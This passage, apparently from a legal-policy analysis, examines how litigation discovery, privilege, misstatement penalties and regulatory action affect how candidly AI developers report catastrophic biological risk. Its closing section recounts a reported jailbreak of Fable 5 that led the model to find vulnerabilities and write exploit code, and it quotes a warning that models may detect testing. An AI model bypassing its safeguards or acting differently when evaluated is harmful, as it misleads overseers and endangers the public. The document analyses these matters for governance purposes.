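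Good records can also help a defendant. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation reduces the liability of responsible AI developers. American courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, not merely whether it matched its competitors. In a well-known 1930s case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking a working radio receiver, even though few tugboats carried one. A developer that can show what it tested, what it found and how it responded has evidence that it met the standard. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure.

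This argument is convincing for a developer that acted on its findings. In the hypothetical case, the April summary would help the company if the extra filters were a serious response to the virologists' concern, and hurt it if they were cheap and untested. The lawyer reviewing the draft in April doesn't know which account a jury will believe. Kierans and colleagues also report that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and they want AI developers to bear similar responsibility. If courts agreed, a record of a known weakness in the filters would become more useful to plaintiffs.

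A minimal filing would protect the company only partly. The families can obtain the trial data and the virologists' comments whether or not the April summary mentioned them. If the summary left out the comments, the families' lawyer could show the jury both and ask why. Filing less does let the company avoid giving the government a plain statement of the danger in its own name. Such a statement would be easier to present to a jury than a spreadsheet, and evidence rules generally allow an opponent to use a party's own statement against it.

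Discovery gives lawyers some reason to shorten the filing and a stronger reason to discourage staff from writing down opinions at all. Discouraging written opinions does more harm to candor, because officials cannot ask for an assessment that nobody wrote.

### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them. If an evaluator emails a company lawyer to ask whether a test score triggers a reporting duty, the company can withhold the email but must still produce the score.

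Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Judges protect a lawyer's opinions and legal theories much more strongly. Most of the March results would fall outside the protection because a developer runs biological tests to decide whether to release a model and to comply with the law, and would run them even if nobody sued.

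Including a lawyer in a conversation may not protect it from disclosure in a lawsuit. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce internal Slack messages about its deletion of datasets of pirated books, as part of a copyright case brought by authors. Lawyers had been in the channels, but the judge found that most of the messages did not ask for legal advice. OpenAI contested the ruling. The case did not concern safety tests, but evaluators at AI companies discuss their results on the same kind of channel.

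A more determined company could have its law firm hire the virologists and receive their report. Companies have tried this with data-breach investigations, with mixed results. If it worked, the frankest account of the risk would be in a privileged memo. The company would have a reason to keep the memo's contents out of the state filing, because giving privileged material to an outsider normally ends the privilege.

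### The privilege for self-criticism

Some federal judges have recognized a privilege for organizations that examine their own failings. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). After a patient died, his estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed his care. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticize colleagues candidly if a plaintiff could read their comments. Most states later protected medical peer review by statute, but courts have disagreed about extending this protection to other industries.

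In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit declined to apply the self-critical analysis privilege to voluntary, routine safety reviews done before an accident. The judges thought companies would conduct such reviews anyway to avoid lawsuits and a bad reputation, and noted that manufacturers had kept testing their products after the Ford case. They were more sympathetic to protecting investigations done after an accident, where fear of disclosure seemed more likely to discourage honest analysis.

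A more generous ruling made the same distinction. In *Reichhold Chemicals, Inc. v. Textron, Inc.* (N.D. Fla. 1994), the owner of a polluted factory site wanted to withhold 13 documents from the former owners it was suing. The judge read them all and protected six reports on past pollution and its causes. He added that what a company knew about a risk before it acted should ordinarily be open to discovery. An opponent who showed special need could still obtain the protected reports.

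The March test came before both the release and the attack, so it would be unprotected under both decisions. A frank investigation after the attack would have a better chance of protection. This is awkward for public safety, because even the courts most willing to protect self-criticism would not protect a warning that might have prevented the disaster.

The developer can also argue that it is unfair to make a company give an opponent damaging self-assessments that the government required it to write. The judges in *Dowling* acknowledged that this may be unfair but did not decide the question. The argument could cover the April summary, which SB 53 requires, but it does not extend to tests the developer chose to run.

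These questions probably would not arise in the families' suit. Federal courts apply state privilege law to state-law claims, and the California Court of Appeal explained in *Marylander* that California courts cannot create privileges the Legislature has not enacted unless a constitution requires one. Federal privilege law would govern the investors' securities claim, so the developer could at least raise the self-critical privilege there.

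The reasoning in *Dowling* is also limited evidence about candor. The judges predicted that companies would keep doing safety reviews, but they gave no data on how frankly employees write when they expect a plaintiff to read the result. A company can run the same tests as before while recording much less of what its experts thought.

### Sharing with the government alone

Suppose the developer gives the state its law firm's memo as well as the April summary, on the understanding that the state will keep both confidential. The developer wants the memo to stay privileged against everyone else. Lawyers call this selective waiver.

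In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1977), a company had given its lawyers' report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in a single paragraph that the company had waived its privilege only toward the agency. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

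Other appeals courts refused to follow, including the Tenth Circuit in *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006). Qwest, a telephone company, gave the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents while they were investigating it. Both agencies signed confidentiality agreements, but these allowed disclosure when the law required it or when it would further the agency's work. Shareholders who were suing Qwest asked for the same pages. The court upheld an order to produce them, apart from lawyers' opinions, which Qwest could black out. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Qwest Case Involving Document Production* (2006) reported that the Supreme Court had declined to take the case and that many of the shareholders had settled for $450 million.

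In California's federal courts, a person who gives privileged documents to the government can lose the right to withhold them from private parties, even if the government promised confidentiality. The Ninth Circuit ruled this way in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012), which arose from a dispute over Superman. A film producer had asked prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files, and he gave them the documents in return for a letter promising not to pass them to private parties unless the law or a court required it. DC Comics, which was suing him, then asked for the documents and won. The court reasoned that attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, not to encourage people to share documents with the government, and that the letter did not change this. The judges also noted that Congress had considered and declined to adopt a general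 rule of selective waiver, which would let people share privileged documents with the government and still withhold them from others.

These cases give mixed evidence about candor. Qwest handed over a very large number of privileged pages without any assurance that the courts would protect them, which supports the judges' view that companies cooperate anyway. But it withheld another 390,000 pages, and because it was facing a criminal investigation, it had far more to gain from pleasing the government than a developer has when it files a routine quarterly summary.

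A legal duty to file a report may affect whether filing it waives privilege. Steskal (2012), in *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials*, notes that the *Pacific Pictures* decision left open the possibility that privilege survives an involuntary disclosure. The producer in that case had asked for his own subpoena, faced no charges and redacted nothing. Steskal contrasts this with a 2008 California decision, *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court*, where the court held that companies under investigation kept their privilege after cooperating. The court called the threat of regulatory action and indictment a means of coercion "more powerful than a court order".

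Our developer could cite *Regents* in the families' suit, where California law applies. But SB 53 requires a summary of a risk assessment, not a legal memo, so a court could well treat attaching the memo as voluntary. A developer that gives the state more than the law requires therefore runs a greater risk of losing its privilege.

Congress has solved this problem for banks through 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), under which people who give information to a bank regulator in the course of supervision keep any privilege they could assert against others. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that the protection spares banks from choosing between making a mandatory disclosure and keeping their privilege. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can fully interview a bank's in-house lawyers and examine their records, while privilege usually limits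 what SEC and Justice Department investigators can ask. This is some evidence that the protection produces fuller disclosure, though bank regulators also have unusual power to demand it.

Section 1828(x) covers only the regulators it names. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it did not at first add the bureau to the list. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* describes the bureau's argument that it had the same authority as the older regulators anyway. Congress later added the bureau by name. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT are not bank supervisors, so a developer that sends them safety reports cannot rely on that law.

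Copying the statute for AI would help protect legal memos but not most of the other records, because section 1828(x) only preserves privilege that already exists. The trial scores, the virologists' messages and the April summary were never privileged. Legislators would need something closer to Hawaii's rule to keep the summary itself out of a lawsuit.

### Protective orders

A judge can limit who sees a document that a party has to produce, which would be the most useful protection for detailed biological results. A protective order could restrict the material to outside lawyers and approved experts, require them to read it on an isolated computer, and forbid any use outside the lawsuit. The judge could also seal technical passages in court papers. Few plaintiffs would object, since they need to prove that the company knew of a danger and don't need to publish a protocol.

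The order would do little to ease the fear of liability. The families' lawyers could still question the chief executive about the summary, give it to their experts and ask to show it to the jury. A judge would readily keep a laboratory method secret, but is less likely to do so for the company's admission that it could not rule out serious uplift.

Producing documents in one case can also lead to producing them in others. Qwest told the Tenth Circuit that if it gave the documents to one group of plaintiffs, agreements in related cases would oblige it to give them to other plaintiffs too. After a biological attack, a developer could expect many suits in several states, and a privilege lost in one suit would be difficult to recover in the others.

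### Early disputes over AI companies' records

No public lawsuit has yet tested a confidential filing on biological risk, but other suits against AI developers give some idea of what plaintiffs will ask for.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to release it before a competitor's product. The test schedule, the results and any objections from safety staff are therefore central to the case. A family suing over a biological attack would ask for the same types of records.

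*Musk v. OpenAI* shows that discovery can reach documents meant for only a few readers. Opposing lawyers obtained a 52-page memo criticizing OpenAI's chief executive, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had written for the independent directors. When they questioned him about it in October 2025, two years after he wrote it, he testified that he had sent it in a form designed to disappear because he feared a leak. The transcript became public within weeks. The memo concerned management rather than test results, but Sutskever had taken more care to keep it secret than most evaluators would.

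### Investigators

Government investigators have wider powers than private plaintiffs, and most can act before anyone has been hurt.

**State attorneys general.** SB 53 lets California's Attorney General, as well as the Office of Emergency Services, pass on incident reports, which implies that the official who enforces the law will often hold them. The Attorney General can also issue subpoenas. The dispute over OpenAI's answers suggests that subpoenas alone may not produce much, but now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to compel answers. The developer in our example would face both routes. If the April summary seemed thin, the Attorney General could demand the data behind it.

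The **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices. According to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster, no general federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has done no concrete harm. The FTC could still act if a company concealed known dangers or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A confidential filing would be useful evidence because investigators could compare it with what the company told customers. If the April summary reports that two virologists were alarmed but the system card is reassuring, the candid summary creates the legal problem. A developer can avoid this by disclosing the concerns just as frankly in public or by toning down the confidential report.

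The privilege for self-criticism would not protect a confidential report from the FTC. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a federal appeals court refused to apply it when a government agency, rather than a private litigant, sought the documents.

A congressional committee can subpoena a developer directly. Committees have long claimed that they may disregard attorney-client privilege, although the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that witnesses keep it. A committee can also ask a federal agency for information a developer has shared. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2020) explains that an agency may not use the act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, though it may have other grounds, such as executive privilege. So if a developer voluntarily gives biological results to federal evaluators, the exemption for confidential business information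 does not protect those results from a congressional request. Members of Congress who obtain the results can discuss them in a hearing, and the Constitution protects the members from being sued for doing so.

A confidential report could also reach criminal prosecutors. CNA reports that the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime laws if it believed a company had knowingly or recklessly allowed an AI system's misconduct.

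These powers matter more for everyday candor than a possible lawsuit over a disaster, because an FTC lawyer or a committee chair could ask for the April summary in May even if no disaster has occurred.

### Documents filed in Europe

Suppose the developer also sells its model in the EU and has sent the European AI Office a full model report. An American plaintiff would have great difficulty getting the report from the Office, because Article 78 of the AI Act binds the officials who receive it to confidentiality. But Article 78 does not protect the copy that the developer keeps, probably in California.

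The developer could ask the judge to respect European law, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), a foreign secrecy rule does not prevent an American court from ordering production. The judge considers how important the document is, how specific the request is, where the document originated, whether the plaintiff can get the information another way, and which country's interests would suffer more. A letter from the Commission objecting to disclosure would carry some weight, but the results are hard to predict. In a 2002 vitamin cartel case, a federal court in Washington ordered companies to produce submissions they had made to the Commission. In a 2007 case about rubber chemicals, a federal court in California refused a similar request out of respect for the Commission's objections.

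The European model report is likely to be the most detailed account of biological risk that any government receives, so it would also be the most attractive to plaintiffs. Because American discovery rules could put the report in front of a jury, a developer could write it with that jury in mind, and European regulators would then learn less from it.

### Reporting aloud to avoid discovery

Competition law provides direct evidence that discovery can change how companies report. A company that has secretly fixed prices with its competitors can confess to the European Commission, and the first to do so can escape a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In return, it has to describe the cartel in detail, including who took part, when they met and what they agreed.

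A written confession of this kind would be ideal evidence for American plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses from a price-fixing cartel. Companies and their lawyers feared that confessing in Brussels would cost them more in American courts than they saved in fines. The Commission therefore began to accept oral confessions. A company's lawyer dictates the statement at the Commission's offices, and officials record and transcribe it. The company leaves without a copy, so it has no document to hand over. In its 2006 leniency notice, the Commission explained that discovery orders should not discourage companies from cooperating, or leave those that confess worse off than those that stay silent. The other cartel members may read the statement to defend themselves but may not make mechanical or electronic copies. In 2014 the EU also barred member states' courts from ordering the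 disclosure of leniency statements.

In this case, fear of legal discovery led the Commission to redesign its procedure. The companies changed the form of their reports but kept the detail, because a vague confession would not have earned immunity. A court could still order a company to produce emails, diaries and price lists from the time of the cartel.

AI developers could try something similar by filing a short written summary and then briefing officials in person on how worried the virologists were and how likely the team thinks serious misuse is. This would be an easy way for a developer to be more candid if it fears its own words being used against it in court. SB 53 doesn't prohibit a briefing, but its penalty clause refers to the failure to transmit a "compliant document", so a briefing alone would probably not satisfy the duty to file.

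Oral briefings work less well for biological findings than for cartels. A lawyer can dictate an account of a cartel's meetings and agreements in an afternoon, but an uplift trial produces tables and confidence intervals that officials need to check and may want to compare with the next year's results. If the officials who heard the briefing leave, their successors will have only their notes, which a subpoena could also reach. The developer also has much less to gain from candor. A cartel member that confesses fully can avoid a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, while a developer that describes its doubts in detail gets no more under the state laws than it would for a two-paragraph summary.

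## Penalties for false, incomplete or late statements

Fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to write less in a confidential filing, but leaving out too much can itself break the law. Some penalty clauses punish only deliberate lies, while others also cover careless mistakes or missing information. How much a developer can safely leave out depends on which kind applies, and its lawyers will draft the filing accordingly.

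### California and New York

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it applies to confidential summaries as well as system cards. The act does not define "materially", but courts usually ask whether a statement was important enough to affect the decision of the person relying on it. Here, that person would be an official deciding whether to step in.

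Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only large developers are liable. The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. The same cap applies to failing to report an incident as required, which presumably includes reporting it late. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a misleading sentence repeated in four quarterly summaries could be one violation or four.

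The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless statement can still lead to a penalty. The developer would probably have to prove that the exception applies, since courts normally expect this of a party that relies on one.

SB 53 does not mention omissions, although a true statement can mislead because of what it leaves out. An attorney general could call the minimal summary of the Active Site trial misleading because it omits how easily the trial could have missed a large effect. The developer would reply that it had reported the main result, and might well win.

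New York legislators used the same wording for the ban and the exception. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The amended act contains neither "knowingly" nor "omissions". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The earlier wording was better for an agency that wants frank estimates, because it punished developers for hiding a result but not for getting one wrong. The good-faith exception restores some of the protection for honest mistakes,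 but nothing in the amended act fully replaces the express ban on omissions.

### The European Union

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a general-purpose AI model provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American state laws, the article expressly penalizes incomplete information.

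The maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Three percent of that is already about $1 billion.

It is less clear which documents the clause covers. The words about incomplete information appear in the same item as the duty to answer a formal request under Article 91, so a provider could argue that they apply only to its answers. An incomplete model report that nobody had requested would then fall outside this item, though the Commission could still fine the provider for breaching the underlying duty to assess and reduce the risk. The parallel clause for national authorities is more explicit. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows that it penalizes misleading information given "in reply to a request",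 with a lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

Article 91 also allows a provider's lawyers to respond on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the response is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

### Federal officials and customers

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal body, or to conceal a material fact from one by a trick or scheme. Individuals face up to five years in prison. The law also covers voluntary statements, including what a developer tells federal evaluators, but it does not ordinarily cover a filing with a state agency.

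Section 1001 does little to stop a minimal filing. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a perjury case, a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads, and many courts have applied the same reasoning to section 1001. Concealment is also hard to prosecute without a legal duty to disclose, which a developer in a voluntary testing program usually does not have. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had left out facts when asking for ethics advice about a golf trip, because he had no legal duty to disclose them.

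Federal officials are now asking for more reports, so the statute will matter more often. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It also put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices that include root-cause analysis and after-action reports, and opened channels for sharing near misses.

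The FTC Act covers what a company tells its customers. The FTC does not have to prove intent, only that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A confidential filing does not address consumers, so it would not normally violate the act by itself.

| Law | Required state of mind | Do omissions count? | Who enforces it | Maximum |
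|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None stated; exception for statements that are both in good faith and reasonable | Only if they make a statement misleading or a required document noncompliant | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
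| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | Yes, "incomplete" information counts, at least in answers to formal requests | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Knowing and willful | Only as concealment, usually where the law requires disclosure | Justice Department | Five years in prison in most cases; fines generally up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company |
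| FTC Act, section 5 | None | Yes, if likely to mislead consumers | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order rather than a fine for a first violation; more than $50,000 for each breach of an order |

### More detail or vaguer wording

Penalties for omissions make it safer for a company to include more. If they go too far, they lead to defensive filing, in which a company sends hundreds of pages of scores and leaves officials to find the ones that matter. When errors are penalized, vague claims become safer than specific ones. An estimate that a model raises a novice's chance of success by 40% can prove wrong, but nobody can disprove that it "may provide some assistance in certain circumstances".

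A lawyer can respond to both pressures at once by adding background and removing estimates. The resulting filing is long, but an official cannot judge from it how worried to be.

The wording of the laws alone suggests that a developer will write more in its reports to the EU than in those to California. California and New York mainly penalize false or misleading statements, so a short, general summary carries little risk there. In the EU, the same summary could be penalized as incomplete. Nobody outside the agencies can check this prediction.

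### An estimate that a later study revises

Suppose a developer has the Active Site data in April and must report how much its model helps novices. It could write any of these sentences:

- "The model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely."
- "Our best estimate is 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, based on a small trial with novices."
- "The model may help some novices with some tasks."

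In November, a larger study puts the figure at 2.2. The bare number now looks wrong, and the official who relied on it had no way to know how uncertain it was. The range still holds because it includes 2.2. The general sentence also holds, but it would be just as true if the figure were 1.1 or 10.

A harder case is a November result of 3.5, outside the range the developer gave. Even a sound study sometimes gives a range that misses the true value, and most of the laws allow for that. The developer could show that its April estimate was honest and reasonable, which is enough in California and New York. Article 101 would not apply because the developer had not been negligent, and it had not knowingly lied to anyone. The general sentence is riskier in Europe because it leaves out figures the developer had.

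Developers therefore have little legal reason to fear giving an honest estimate that states its uncertainty. Company lawyers may still prefer the general sentence, because a developer that gives no number has less to defend. To show in a good-faith defense that 1.4 was reasonable, the developer would have to produce the trial data and its experts' arguments about them. If the defense relied on legal advice about the wording, the developer would probably lose the privilege for that advice.

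It also has less to correct. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report but doesn't expressly require it to correct a risk summary after new evidence arrives. But the company would struggle to claim the good-faith exception if its next quarterly summary repeated 1.4 after its scientists had read the new study. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter and requires signatories to update a model report when they have reason to think new evidence has seriously undermined their case that the risk is acceptable.

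New York's daily penalty for uncorrected information applies to a separate registration document, not to estimates of biological risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, and lets the state charge $1,000 for each day that false information in the statement goes uncorrected.

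### Securities liability and Anthropic's public offering

Investors in a private company can sue for fraud. If the company sells shares to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact, or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. This rule is much stricter than the one for fraud because the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

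Anthropic is the main example. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it filed publicly on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Section 11 limits damages to the offering price, so $81.3 billion is the theoretical maximum. Any real award would depend on how far the shares fell and why, and investors would have to trace their shares to the offering. The Tech Portal reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, which may make tracing harder.

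Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Their lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for the biological test results, and for any confidential filing about them, before the offering. More people would then read the results and the filing, mainly to check whether the documents agree.

They would worry because of two court decisions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it. A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" may therefore mislead investors if it knows, but doesn't disclose, that two of its five outside virologists disagreed. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw in Google's social network, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue because the company had described a risk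 as hypothetical when it allegedly knew the problem had already occurred.

Anthropic's prospectus contains many warnings of that conditional kind. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company acknowledges that people could misuse AI to design biological weapons (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*) and says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). The draft also warned that models may recognize when someone is testing them, which the company called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Eastern Eye, *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*).

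These are serious admissions, but they are general. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company downplays the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal business. A prospectus can list 93 pages of risks and still downplay the danger. Section 11 penalizes both omissions and errors, so companies naturally respond with a long list of things that might go wrong.

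Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that the company might fail to spot a dangerous capability, so Anthropic can express the same general doubt to a regulator in a confidential filing without contradicting itself. Reporting specific findings is riskier. If the April summary reports that two virologists thought the model had passed the danger threshold, a plaintiff could compare it with the prospectus and argue that the company told investors a problem was possible when it already had evidence of one.

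As with the FTC, a developer could remove the conflict by softening the filing, which is easier than publishing biological details that might help an attacker and would certainly worry investors. If it did, both documents would probably contain the same approved sentence.

A developer could be more candid about a risk in private if it said nothing about that risk in public. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main federal antifraud rule, saying nothing about a subject is not by itself a misleading statement. However, a large AI developer cannot stay silent about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model.

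Under a new rule, a listed company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors, as CNA explains. A worrying biological test result does not trigger the rule.

### Compelled admissions in Europe

European law gives companies some protection against self-incrimination. The leading case is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), about a French chemical company that the Commission suspected of joining a plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company has no general right to silence. It must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if its answers help prove the case against it. But the Commission cannot force it to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. The Court accepted questions about who had met and when, but struck out those that pressed the company to admit taking part in price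 fixing.

The judges based this rule on a company's general right to defend itself, so it very probably applies to requests under the AI Act. But the rule would protect little of what a biological test produces. The Act requires a developer to assess and reduce the risk that a model could help a novice make a virus, but it does not forbid building such a model. A statement that the model raises success 1.4-fold, or that two virologists were alarmed, therefore admits no infringement, and the Commission can demand both facts.

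A finding comes closer to an admission when the developer has promised to act on it. Suppose its safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The Commission could ask what the March test found, when staff concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, and which safeguards were running at release. Under *Orkem* the developer would have to answer, and the answers together might prove that it broke its commitment. It could refuse only a question that required it to admit the breach, such as "Did you release the model in breach of your obligations?"

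A developer that withheld a capability finding by citing *Orkem* would therefore have a weak case. The rule may still affect how the developer writes its report. An account of why managers chose to release the model is closer to an admission than a table of scores is, so a cautious lawyer would cut the account first. It is also uncertain whether *Orkem* covers a model report, because the developer submits it without the Commission asking a question.

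### Enforcement to date

By late November 2026, no authority appeared to have penalized an AI developer for a false, incomplete or late report about catastrophic risk.

The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August. Its rules for such cases came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and they give a developer access to the file and a chance to reply in writing to preliminary findings. A fine within four months would have been surprisingly quick. The Commission's known steps so far are information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. A formal request under Article 91 strengthens its position because an incomplete answer then clearly falls within the penalty clause.

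California's lawsuit against OpenAI asks for civil penalties, but the court has not ruled. The state has announced no action over the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. Delay has so far drawn criticism but no penalty. Hoefer notes that Philadelphia police objected to the roughly two months Anthropic took to detect and report its model's false homicide tip, but nobody was hurt and the case probably met none of SB 53's incident definitions.

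Reuters reported in September that the FTC was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI. According to the National Law Review, the task force will also write guidance on prosecuting cases and judging companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges, which would probably slow them down, according to the article.

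Lawyers drafting the first New York summaries in 2027 will probably have no court decision on whether a summary that is true but gives little detail counts as misleading.

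## Later regulation and the decision to test and report

A careful lawyer can protect a developer from penalties for false statements, but an accurate report can also hurt the developer. If a company tells officials that its new model may help people make a virus, the officials have a reason to restrict the model before any disaster happens. A company about to release a product may worry more about this than about a lawsuit that might never come.

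The mildest restriction is a delayed release. Under the executive order of June 2026, federal officials can vet a new model for up to a month before its public release if the developer agrees, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. A worried official would therefore have to ask for a delay, but few companies would want to launch a model over the government's objection.

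The European Commission has stronger powers. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it formally request extra safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. A model report with a worrying biological result would be an obvious reason to start an evaluation.

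Legislatures act more slowly but affect more companies. California officials can send incident reports to lawmakers, who can then tighten SB 53 for every developer.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest restriction so far was an export control. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

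Officials had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It did not explain the concern in any detail either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

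The finding behind the order came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of their report, which described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. AiNews' *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight*, citing Reuters, adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns with senior officials. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company does not share details of such discussions.

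Anthropic does not mention a filing of its own as a cause in either of its accounts, so the case does not show a government punishing a developer for a candid report. Nor does it show that candor protects a developer. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others to attack Fable's safeguards and find weaknesses. It had also said publicly that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. Officials still acted when a jailbreak turned up. But hiding the weakness would not have helped, because an outsider found it within days.

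Anthropic thought the response was out of proportion. It tested other models, including several much weaker ones, and reports that all of them could reproduce the code Fable 5 had written. In its June statement, the company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. These tests and arguments come from one side, and the letter, as Anthropic describes it, did not set out the government's evidence.

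The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security work. That day, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. The restriction therefore led Anthropic to promise more reporting, though a company has little choice about cooperating when it needs official permission to sell its best models.

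This was a cybersecurity case, but a lawyer advising a developer about a biological finding would notice that a single report of what Anthropic considered a minor weakness led to every user losing access to a product within hours. A biological finding from the developer's own laboratory would be harder to dispute than a rival's demonstration, and its subject would be more frightening.

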